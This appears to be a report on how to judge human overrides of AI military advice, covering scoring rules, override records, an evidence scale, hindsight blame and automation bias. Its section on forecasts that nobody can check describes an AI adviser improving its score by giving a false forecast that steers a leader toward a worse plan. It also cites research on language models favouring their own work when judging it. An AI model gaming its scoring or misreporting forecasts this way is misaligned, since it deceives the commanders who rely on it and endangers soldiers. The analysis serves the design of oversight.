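Even good rules need people to apply them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would monitor their projects continuously after deployment. The Pentagon's inspector general separately found that funding had ended for a platform that managed data on civilian harm.

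The best-known override of the war involved human advice rather than an AI recommendation. News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026) cites The Atlantic's report that Pentagon leaders repeatedly rejected a recommendation from officers in Germany to send Ukrainian interceptor drones to bases in the Middle East. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six Americans at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. An Army investigation found that none of the sensors had detected the drone, so the interceptors would have helped only if they had come with better sensors or if their crews had detected it some other way. An inquiry would need the text of the recommendation to find out whether the plan would have helped.

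### Sorting advice by what can be checked

An evaluator reviewing rejected AI recommendations should first separate the checkable parts from the rest. A recommendation usually contains several kinds of statement, and the override affects each differently.

| Statement | Example | Can anyone score it after an override? |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claim | "This building is a barracks" | Yes, if somebody looks |
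| Forecast of something the decision does not affect | "The thaw will start by 5 March" | Yes |
| Forecast about the option that was carried out | "If the army holds, it will lose the bridges within a week" | Yes |
| Forecast about the rejected option | "If the army withdraws, it will save most of its infantry" | No |
| Whole course of action | "Withdraw over the bridges" | Not directly |

#### Factual claims

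The most famous override of a machine's factual report happened shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, watching for American missiles with a new satellite warning system. The system reported one launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. No missiles arrived, and investigators later concluded that the satellites had misclassified sunlight on high clouds as rocket engines.

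The warning that the United States had launched five missiles was false regardless of what Petrov reported, so an evaluator can mark his dismissal of it as correct without estimating what would have happened otherwise. The popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war is much harder to support, because it requires estimating what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack that the ground radars did not confirm. They might have waited for the radars.

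An officer who correctly dismisses an alarm may have been lucky. In interviews years later, Petrov said that a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles and that he did not fully trust the new system. These were sensible reasons, but he also put the odds that the alarm was real at about fifty-fifty. Judging how well officers dismiss alarms requires many cases, including alarms that officers believed.

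When both the system and the officer give probabilities, the Brier score can compare them. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim was true, 0 if false), so lower is better. Suppose the software gives a 90% chance that a building is a barracks and the officer gives 30%. If the building is a barracks, the software scores 0.01 and the officer scores 0.49. If it is not, the software scores 0.81 and the officer scores 0.09.

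| The building is | Software's score | Officer's score |
|---|---|---|
| A barracks | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 |
| A school | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |

One building can't show who is the better judge, but the average over several hundred can.

The weak point is that somebody has to look. A missile either arrives or does not, but nobody is obliged to find out what a building was after an officer declined to bomb it. The evaluator should therefore check a sample of both the accepted and the rejected targets. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets in a week and officers reject 50 of them. Checkers examine all 50, and a random 100 of the 950 that officers accepted. They find that 30 of the rejected targets and two of the accepted ones were not military. Two in 100 is 19 in 950, so the estimate for the week is:

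| | Military | Not military | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Accepted (estimated) | 931 | 19 | 950 |
| Total | 951 | 49 | 1,000 |

On these invented figures, the officers caught 30 of the software's 49 mistakes, or 61%, and rejected 20 genuine targets. Press reports would cover only some of the 19 mistakes that got through. The figure of 19 is a rough estimate because it rests on two errors in a sample of 100 accepted targets. The true number among all 950 accepted targets could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 67, so the officers may have caught as few as 31% of the mistakes or as many as 94%. A bigger sample of accepted targets would narrow this range much more than extra work on the rejected ones.

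An officer can also accept the software's claim about a target and rightly reject the strike. An article in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical compound that holds a senior enemy commander. A strike would be lawful, but the commander is in contact with a faction that is quietly exploring a ceasefire. If the officer lets him go, the software was right about who was in the compound, but that doesn't settle whether he should have been attacked. The evaluator therefore needs to score the claim and the decision separately.

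#### Forecasts and whole plans

Some of a plan's forecasts can usually still be checked after a leader overrides it. If the AI system in the river case predicts a thaw by 5 March, that can be checked against the weather log. If it forecasts a 70% chance of losing the army by holding, the surrender is evidence for that forecast, though only from one case. But if it forecasts a 20% chance of loss in a withdrawal, that can never be tested, because the army did not withdraw.

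Some forecasts can't be checked against what happened because the override could have changed the outcome they predict. The forecast "The enemy will attack the bridges on 6 March" came true, but perhaps only because the army was still in the town. The evaluator has to consider whether the override could have had this effect before scoring a forecast.

A system's good record on forecasts that can be checked is only weak evidence that its other forecasts are reliable, because the two kinds require different skills. A system may predict weather and fuel use very well but predict poorly how a frightened corps commander will behave on a crowded bridge.

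A whole course of action that a leader overrode can't be scored directly, because nobody carried it out. An evaluator can only estimate how it would have gone from other evidence, such as enemy records, similar cases, wargames and validated simulations. A course of action for a single strike comes closest to being checkable, because it consists mostly of facts and short-range forecasts, such as whether the aircraft had the fuel or the munition could penetrate the roof. A plan for a landing has hundreds of interdependent conditions, and far more of it can't be checked.

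### The override record

The evidence needed to judge an override is easiest to collect when the override happens. The table lists what the record should contain.

| Field | What to store | What an inquiry can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model and its settings, the standing instructions it ran under and the software around it | To find out which system gave the advice |
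| Inputs | Everything the system drew on, with the source and date of each item | To see whether the advice rested on old or false data |
| Alternatives offered | The recommendation as it appeared on the screen, the other options in order, and those the system filtered out | To describe the rejected plan |
| Stated probabilities | The chance of success and loss for each option, with a definition and a date | To score the forecasts |
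| Time available | When the advice arrived, when the decision was due, when it came and what else was waiting | To judge whether anyone could have checked |
| What the human knew | Facts missing from the inputs, and where they came from | To tell knowledge from stubbornness |
| Reason given | A sentence or two, before the result is known | To see what the disagreement was about |
| Decision | Who decided, with what authority, and what they ordered instead | To establish who overrode what |

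The Minab strike shows why every input needs a date. If the record had shown that the image on the screen was seven years old, an investigator could have found the fault in minutes, and an officer might have noticed it before the strike. The analyst's 2019 note would still have been missing from the inputs because it was in a tool that was not connected, so an inquiry should also compare the stored inputs with what the rest of the intelligence service held on the day of the strike.

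The record should include the options that the system filtered out, because software can make a decision before any human sees it. War on the Rocks calls this a "triage trap". If the software considered 20 plans and displayed three, an officer who picks the second has overridden the top recommendation but has also accepted the removal of the other 17, probably without knowing it.

An inquiry needs to establish what a system's probabilities refer to. Many systems display a confidence score, which may measure how closely an image matches a pattern rather than the chance that a plan will succeed. If "92%" referred to the shape of a roof and an inquiry treats it as a forecast of victory, the rest of its analysis will rest on that error.

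An example from the Lantos Commission's hearing shows what belongs under "what the human knew". In Kirkuk in 2004, an American squad leader, Nick Ellison, saw two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Software using a drone's camera would have had data on the gun and the shots, but probably not on the man's expression. The entry "He looked frightened, not hostile" would be enough.

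Political leaders will often have to keep secret what they knew. A leader who has spoken privately with an ally can put what they learned in a sealed annex, which an inquiry with the right clearance can open later.

The recorded reason for an override should make clear whether the human disputed the forecast or the priorities. "The photographs are old" and "we can't abandon the town while the ally is wavering" need different checks. A drop-down menu would be quicker than a sentence, but people in a hurry choose the first item. Speaking a sentence for the software to transcribe takes about ten seconds.

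The main practical objection is that there may be too little time to fill in the log. A thousand strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision, according to War on the Rocks, but that figure assumes one person makes the decisions in turn. Staffs work on many targets at once and choose some of them long before, so the real time was probably longer. Still, when Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for leaving his log blank that night, he answered that he had had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. The software should fill in every field except the last three, and for a single strike it can fill in the decision too, leaving the human two short answers to write.

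The same record has to exist for recommendations that people accept, though they need not give a reason each time. Without it, nobody can compare overrides with acceptances. Recommendations that expired because nobody got to them need their own label, because counting them as overrides would credit officers with judgments they never made.

### Why a rerun may give different advice

If a record is incomplete and an inquiry gives the same question to the same AI system, the new recommendation may differ from the original, even after only a few weeks.

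Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same model with the same input can produce a different plan. Even without that randomness, small rounding differences between computers, or between a busy machine and an idle one, can occasionally change a word, which then affects the rest of the plan. The company may also have updated or withdrawn the model, and the standing instructions may have changed. The databases may have changed too, because live intelligence systems overwrite old positions with new ones. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the Lantos Commission that statistical AI systems can give substantially different outputs after relatively small changes in their inputs, and that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system produced a recommendation.

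One rerun can be misleading. Vals found that Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials, so an investigator who tried it once would have a 31% chance of concluding that the model would never have made the mistake. Over ten trials, the chance that it never marked the school would be 0.31¹⁰, or less than one in 100,000.

A stored copy of the AI's advice is better evidence than any rerun. If the inquiry also has the saved model, its settings and the original inputs, it should rerun the model at least a hundred times and report how often each recommendation came up. It should not use a newer version, which may have been trained on news reports of the disaster and so have a form of hindsight.

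Asking the model to explain its old advice is unreliable because the explanation is new text, and the steps it lists may not be the ones that produced the recommendation. People also misremember their reasons, but after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, investigators could question several analysts and compare their answers with the video to reconstruct what they had seen and assumed.

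### A scale of evidence

This report proposes the scale below, which no armed force uses. The scale grades the evidence that an override caused a loss. A panel that does not know the outcome grades the decision itself. Each grade on the scale includes all the requirements of the grades before it.

| Grade | Verdict the evidence supports | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No verdict | Nothing. Every case starts here |
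| 1 | The rejected advice was accurate on the facts it depended on | A record of the advice from before the outcome, and a check by people independent of the system and of the person who overrode it |
| 2 | The rejected plan could have been carried out | Evidence that the troops, time and routes existed, and an opponent in a wargame who tried to stop the plan |
| 3 | The override raised the risk of loss | Estimates from at least two independent sources. The chance of loss must be lower under the rejected plan even at the least favourable end of their ranges |
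| 4 | The override probably caused the loss | A lower bound on the probability of necessity that stays above 50% at the least favourable end of the ranges |

The scale needs a verdict that the override probably did not cause the loss, because otherwise an inquiry could only blame the override or reach no conclusion. An inquiry can report this verdict if the upper bound on the probability of necessity stays below 50% even at the end of the ranges least favourable to the person who overrode. If the plan needed a bridge that the enemy had already destroyed, the inquiry can reach this verdict without estimating anything else.

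Some of the thresholds are a matter of choice. The 50% is borrowed from civil courts, and a ministry that intends to dismiss an officer might want 75%. Few historical cases would comfortably meet the minimum of two independent sources. An inaccurate plan might still have succeeded by luck, so an inquiry could object to making grade 1 a condition for the rest. But correcting a plan's false belief about the enemy makes it a different plan, and the inquiry would then have to judge a version that nobody offered.

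#### The river case with an AI adviser

Suppose the recommendation to withdraw came from an AI planning system on the morning of 3 March. The system estimated a 70% chance that the army would be lost if it held the town and a 20% chance if it withdrew. Its inputs included photographs of two enemy tank divisions nearby. The leader, who knew that a relief corps was two days' march away, refused to withdraw. The system had no data on the relief corps.

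If nobody recorded what the system recommended, the case stays at grade 0, even if an officer recalls after the surrender that "the computer told us to leave". He may be thinking of a different day, or of an option that the system listed third.

With the record, an investigator can compare the photographs with captured enemy diaries. The two divisions were where the system placed them, which gives grade 1. Both bridges stood until 6 March, and the army had enough trucks. In a wargame, the officer playing the enemy rushed the bridges on 5 March, but most of the infantry still got across. That gives grade 2.

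Independent experts, and a separate study of similar withdrawals, then put the chance of loss between 55% and 65% for holding and between 20% and 40% for withdrawing. Withdrawing is safer even if one takes the lowest figure for holding and the highest for withdrawing, so the case reaches grade 3. It doesn't reach grade 4, because the lower bound on the probability of necessity could be well under 50%:

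least favourable: 1 − 0.40/0.55 = 27%

most favourable: 1 − 0.20/0.65 = 69%

The weather log then becomes available and shows low cloud. Given low cloud, the sources put the chance of loss at 70–90% for holding and 5–25% for withdrawing. The least favourable lower bound is now 1 − 0.25/0.70, or 64%, so the case reaches grade 4. If the log had shown clear skies, under which the two options have similar chances of loss, the case might have dropped back to grade 2.

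The leader may still have decided well. The inquiry can load the saved model, add the relief corps to the original inputs and run the model a hundred times. If it now recommends holding in 80 of the runs, the leader probably disagreed with it because he had information it lacked. If it still recommends withdrawing almost every time, the relief corps does less to justify his decision, although the model could be wrong about that too.

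### The system as judge of its own plan

The AI system's own figures would have put the river case at grade 4 on the first morning, without diaries, a wargame or a weather log. A 70% chance of loss for holding and 20% for withdrawing give a lower bound of 1 − 0.20/0.70, or 71%. But the 20% is the figure in dispute, and running the system again would not confirm it.

A simulator that shares a planning system's data or assumptions will repeat any errors in them, so a pass from it is weak evidence that a rejected plan would have worked. If the planning system's database lists a school as a barracks, a simulator that uses the same database will record a strike on the school as a successful strike on a barracks. As an invented example, suppose an inquiry thinks there is an even chance that the rejected plan would have worked. If an independent wargame passes 80% of plans that would work and 30%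 of plans that would not, a pass raises the chance to 73%. The vendor's simulator, which shares the planning system's assumptions about the enemy, might pass 95% of the good plans and 90% of the bad ones. A pass from it would raise the chance only to 51%, because it passes nearly every plan.

Selecting the best-scoring plan makes the effect of simulator errors worse. A planning system compares many options in a simulator and recommends the one with the highest score, which tends to be one the simulator overrates. If 20 plans each have a true 50% chance of success, and the simulator's estimates are typically off by ten points in either direction, the highest estimate will be 69% on average. If the leader rejects that plan and the inquiry uses the same simulator, it will get 69% again. A different simulator with independent errors would give about 50%.

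Language models can also be biased judges of their own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models tended to rate their own summaries above those written by other models and by people, and that models better at recognising their own text favoured it more. The size of the effect may differ for military plans, but an inquiry should not assume that it disappears.

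Vendors also have a financial stake in how their advice is judged. A vendor whose rejected advice proves right can use that to sell its product, and one whose accepted advice killed civilians may face lawsuits. Palantir's reply about Minab, that the data were not its responsibility, may be entirely correct, but the company would say the same if it were false. Similar caution applies to the armed forces, which can blame software for their officers' mistakes or protect a programme they want to expand. Vals, an outside tester, also has an interest because it sells evaluations. But others could repeat its test from public images, and Anthropic agreed that the results were unacceptable.

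The vendor still has to take part, because it may be the only party that has the old model and knows how the settings worked. An inquiry should treat the vendor like the staff officer who wrote the rejected plan, who hands over his papers, explains his assumptions and answers questions while somebody else estimates whether the plan would have worked.

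## How being scored changes commanders and AI advisers

Once a headquarters keeps override records, its commanders know that someone may read them after a defeat. If the leader in the river case rejects the system's advice and loses the army, a newspaper can print the warning beside the casualty figures. If he accepts the advice and enemy aircraft destroy the army on the road, the file will show only that he followed a recommendation. The two decisions may have been equally sensible, but only the first looks like negligence. Commanders therefore have a reason to accept advice they think is wrong.

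### Blame for rejecting a machine's advice

The best evidence about this kind of blame comes from medicine. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. A hospital AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, and the doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation. This makes four versions of the story, and the treatment harms the patient in all of them. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

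When the AI recommended the standard dose, the doctor who accepted it scored 5.77 and the doctor who rejected it scored 3.87. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, accepting scored 5.09 and rejecting 4.55. So participants gave a lower score to a doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice than to one who gave five times as much on its advice.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. The table shows how many points higher participants rated accepting the advice than rejecting it.

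| Who judged | AI recommended the standard dose | AI recommended the unusual dose |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 1.90 | 0.54 |
| American adults, 2023 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| German adults, 2023 | 0.51 | −0.14 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell by more than half in three years but did not disappear. German physicians imposed it too, although they were more lenient overall. They are the closest group here to a military board, because German courts rely on medical experts much as a board relies on officers. If doctrine is the military equivalent of standard care, an officer takes the greatest personal risk by rejecting AI advice that agrees with doctrine. Advice to withdraw behind a river probably does.

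Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a similar penalty for disagreeing with AI. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits, one of them about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56% sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, and 50% did so when an AI system had also missed the bleeding. When the AI had found it and the radiologist disagreed, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient.

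The jurors may have been fair, because the AI's finding was evidence of bleeding and the radiologist should have looked harder. The penalty is unfair only if jurors think the AI is more reliable than it is. There is some evidence that they do. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleeding, telling jurors how often the AI wrongly gave the all-clear cut support for the patient from half to a third. The study's lead author, Michael Bernstein, says that knowing about AI errors also makes people more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it. An inquiry should therefore see the system's error rates, as they stood on the day, alongside its advice.

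Suppose military boards judged officers as these jurors judged radiologists. An officer faces a 15% chance of disaster if he follows the AI's advice and 12% if he overrides it. The chance that he suffers a disaster and the board blames him is:

following: 0.15 × 0.50 = 7.5%

overriding: 0.12 × 0.75 = 9%

Overriding is safer for his soldiers but riskier for his career. It would protect him only if it cut the risk of disaster by more than a third, to below 10%. The experiments on blame did not test whether people act on such calculations, but Levy told Furze that another study found people behave more cautiously when they know someone will judge them in hindsight. She worried that commanders would avoid risks they ought to take. For an officer with an AI adviser, the cautious choice may be to agree with it.

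People can reduce the penalty by committing to a judgment before they see the AI's. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports an experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that he had failed in his duty of care if he read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if he had also read it beforehand. An officer could similarly record his own view of a target before the software displays its recommendation. This takes time, and it makes little sense when the software found the target.

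The closest military research doesn't settle how officers would be treated. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments on how much the American public blames drone operators when a mistake kills civilians. The experiments varied how much autonomy the machine had, but not whether the operator rejected its advice.

### Reliance when nobody is keeping score

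People can rely too much on AI advice even when they face no blame. Psychologists call this automation bias, and the opposite mistake, rejecting advice that deserves trust, algorithm aversion. Both have led to deaths in war. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people, partly because their automated systems misidentified aircraft and crews relied on the automated settings by default. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

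Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how much 9,000 adults in nine countries relied on advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The analyst or AI then gave its own identification, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. They did so in 23% of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore increase reliance on AI before further training reduces it.

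Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets adopted wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the public. They also switched their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether the adviser was a person or an AI. Training may explain the difference between the groups, but the public did the task three years earlier, and the cadets were already much better in the practice rounds.

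Kahn and colleagues also report that both cadets and the public rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which is probably too high. They say they counted only trials in which the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer. But their totals, 516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for the public, are about what they would have got by counting every easy round with AI advice. In that case, someone who was right, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would have been recorded as rejecting correct advice. The finding about wrong advice is more reliable. When they analysed only trials with wrong advice, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

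More serious scenarios do not prevent overreliance. UC Merced's *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* describes a drone-strike simulation in which researchers first showed participants images of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a strike. Participants' accuracy fell from about 70% on their first choices to about 50% on their final choices, which they made after a robot gave them unreliable advice.

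### Forecasts that nobody can check

Scoring can also distort the advice. A strictly proper scoring rule is one under which forecasters can expect their best score only by reporting what they really believe, as *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) explains. The Brier score is an example. Suppose the staff privately thinks that withdrawing has a 70% chance of success. Its expected score, where lower is better, is:

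if it reports 70%: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

if it reports 90%: 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25

Exaggerating worsens the staff's expected score by 0.04, but only if the army withdraws. If the staff expects the leader to refuse, it can forecast a 90% chance that withdrawing would save the army without being penalized, and it may even benefit from the exaggeration. Suppose the inquiry puts the chance of losing the army by holding at 70%. If it uses the staff's honest estimate of a 30% chance of loss from withdrawing, the probability that the override caused the loss is at least 57%. If it uses the inflated forecast, which implies a 10% chance of loss, the minimum is 86%.

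An adviser can also improve its own score by giving a false forecast for an option so that the leader rejects it. Suppose it thinks a withdrawal has a 60% chance of success and a counter-attack only 10%, and the leader always picks the plan with the higher forecast. If the adviser is honest, the leader withdraws and the adviser's expected score is 0.24. If it claims that withdrawing has only a 5% chance, the leader counter-attacks and probably loses the army, but the adviser's expected score improves to 0.09 because a likely failure is easy to predict.

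All of this can happen without the AI system intending it. If its developers train it to score well on plans that commanders carry out, training may favour whatever produces those scores, and nothing corrects its errors about plans that commanders reject.

### Giving every option a chance

Economists and computer scientists ran into the same problem when designing decision markets. In an ordinary prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. A decision market runs a separate market for each option and uses the prices to help choose one. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explains that, to reward honest forecasts, such a market must choose partly at random, with every option having some chance of being carried out.

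The method is to divide each score by the probability of choosing that option. Suppose the leader prefers to hold the town but lets a computer order the withdrawal 5% of the time. If the army withdraws, the adviser's score for that forecast is multiplied by 1/0.05, or 20. If it holds, the forecast scores nothing. For the adviser who believes 70%, the average is:

honest: 0.05 × 20 × 0.21 = 0.21

exaggerated: 0.05 × 20 × 0.25 = 0.25

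The weight of 20 offsets the 5% probability, so exaggerating lowers a forecaster's expected score as much as it would if the army always withdrew. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters can expect the same payoff as in separate markets for each option. They don't need to know the exact probabilities, as long as they trust that every option has some chance of being chosen. Evaluators weight past overrides the same way, except that here the probability is known because someone set it.

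This is tolerable for many small decisions. If one supply road takes four hours and another six, sending 5% of convoys by the slower road adds an average of six minutes per convoy. About 20 of 400 convoys would take it, which is enough to test the forecasts for that road.

The cost is far higher in a battle. Suppose the leader prefers to withdraw an army of 100,000, and the chance of losing it is 30% if it withdraws and 60% if it holds. A 5% chance of being made to hold would cost, on average:

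0.05 × (0.60 − 0.30) × 100,000 = 1,500 soldiers

That loss is for one decision, and it would yield very little information. Forty such decisions would produce about two random choices, and a single failure of a plan that an adviser had honestly given a 70% chance of success would add 9.8 to the adviser's score. The advisers would also have to believe that the leader would obey the computer. If they expected him to cancel the order whenever it went against him, the rejected plan would again have no chance of being carried out, and they could exaggerate freely. The method is indefensible for air strikes, because it would sometimes mean bombing a building that an officer believed was a school.

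*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* suggests scoring forecasts of an observable stand-in for the result, so that nobody has to choose at random. For the withdrawal, the stand-in might be how many hours both bridges stayed open. Advisers would then have a reason to forecast those hours honestly, but they could still exaggerate everything else about the plan.

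### Safeguards and their costs

No safeguard removes both problems. The four below mainly protect commanders from unfair blame, though the first also shows which bad recommendations they accepted.

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Review a random sample of acceptances as well as overrides | Officers agreeing with the system to avoid review | Reviewers' time |
| Score the reasoning before the result is known | Judging a decision by how it turned out | Works only if the result takes days or weeks |
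| Delay the release of names and files | Officers writing records to protect themselves | Bad commanders may stay in post, and victims wait |
| Keep the record outside the chain of command | Commanders altering or losing it | Another place from which secrets can leak |

If reviewers examine only overrides, an officer who accepts every AI recommendation never has to explain himself. Examining 100 acceptances a week would take about 72 hours of expert time if each took 43 minutes, as in the cardiac arrest reviews. A large headquarters could spare that time. Levy suggests that reviewers of such cases, such as those in the office of the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force, should also see decisions that ended well.

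A panel that scores the reasoning early needs a written account of it, so officers should record why they accepted each important recommendation and a sample of the smaller ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, supports similar advice for doctors, who should be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation without relying on the fact that the system made it. Officers may, however, dictate the same safe phrase every time. They may also rerun the system until it agrees with them. If it recommends withdrawing in 80% of runs, five runs have a 67% chance of producing at least one recommendation to hold, so the software should log every run.

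Delayed release works best if overall error rates still come out every year and the law fixes the release date in advance, for example five years after the decision. Otherwise officials will choose a convenient moment. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon plans to hold its report on the Minab school strike until after the November elections.

An outside auditor can detect changes to a secret record without reading it. The headquarters keeps the file and sends the auditor a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents. Any later change to the file produces a different code. The fingerprint doesn't prevent someone from destroying the file, so an inquiry would still need a sealed copy stored elsewhere.

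### Leniency and the reckless leader

These protections could also shelter people who deserve blame. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that some military ethicists worry soldiers will take less care the more they can blame their technological aids. The medical experiments make this plausible, because participants thought better of doctors who followed the AI's advice even though it had harmed the patient. A leader who never reads the staff's paper would benefit from a sealed file, a slow inquiry and a rule against judging by results.

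The protection should therefore depend on what the person did at the time. In American civil aviation, pilots who report their own unintentional violations to a NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but not if the violation involved a crime or an accident. A defence ministry could not exclude every disaster, since disasters are what the protection is for. It could protect anyone who recorded an honest reason before the outcome was known, and withdraw protection for missing records, false entries, crimes and unopened warnings. Officers in combat would need some allowance for missing entries, but a leader who had three days to decide would not.

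Such rules work better on officers than on supreme leaders, who can often dismiss the auditor or have the file destroyed. If a country has a parliament or court that the leader cannot dismiss, that body could hold the sealed copy. In a dictatorship, the record may reach investigators only if an enemy captures it, as happened with the German papers on Dunkirk.
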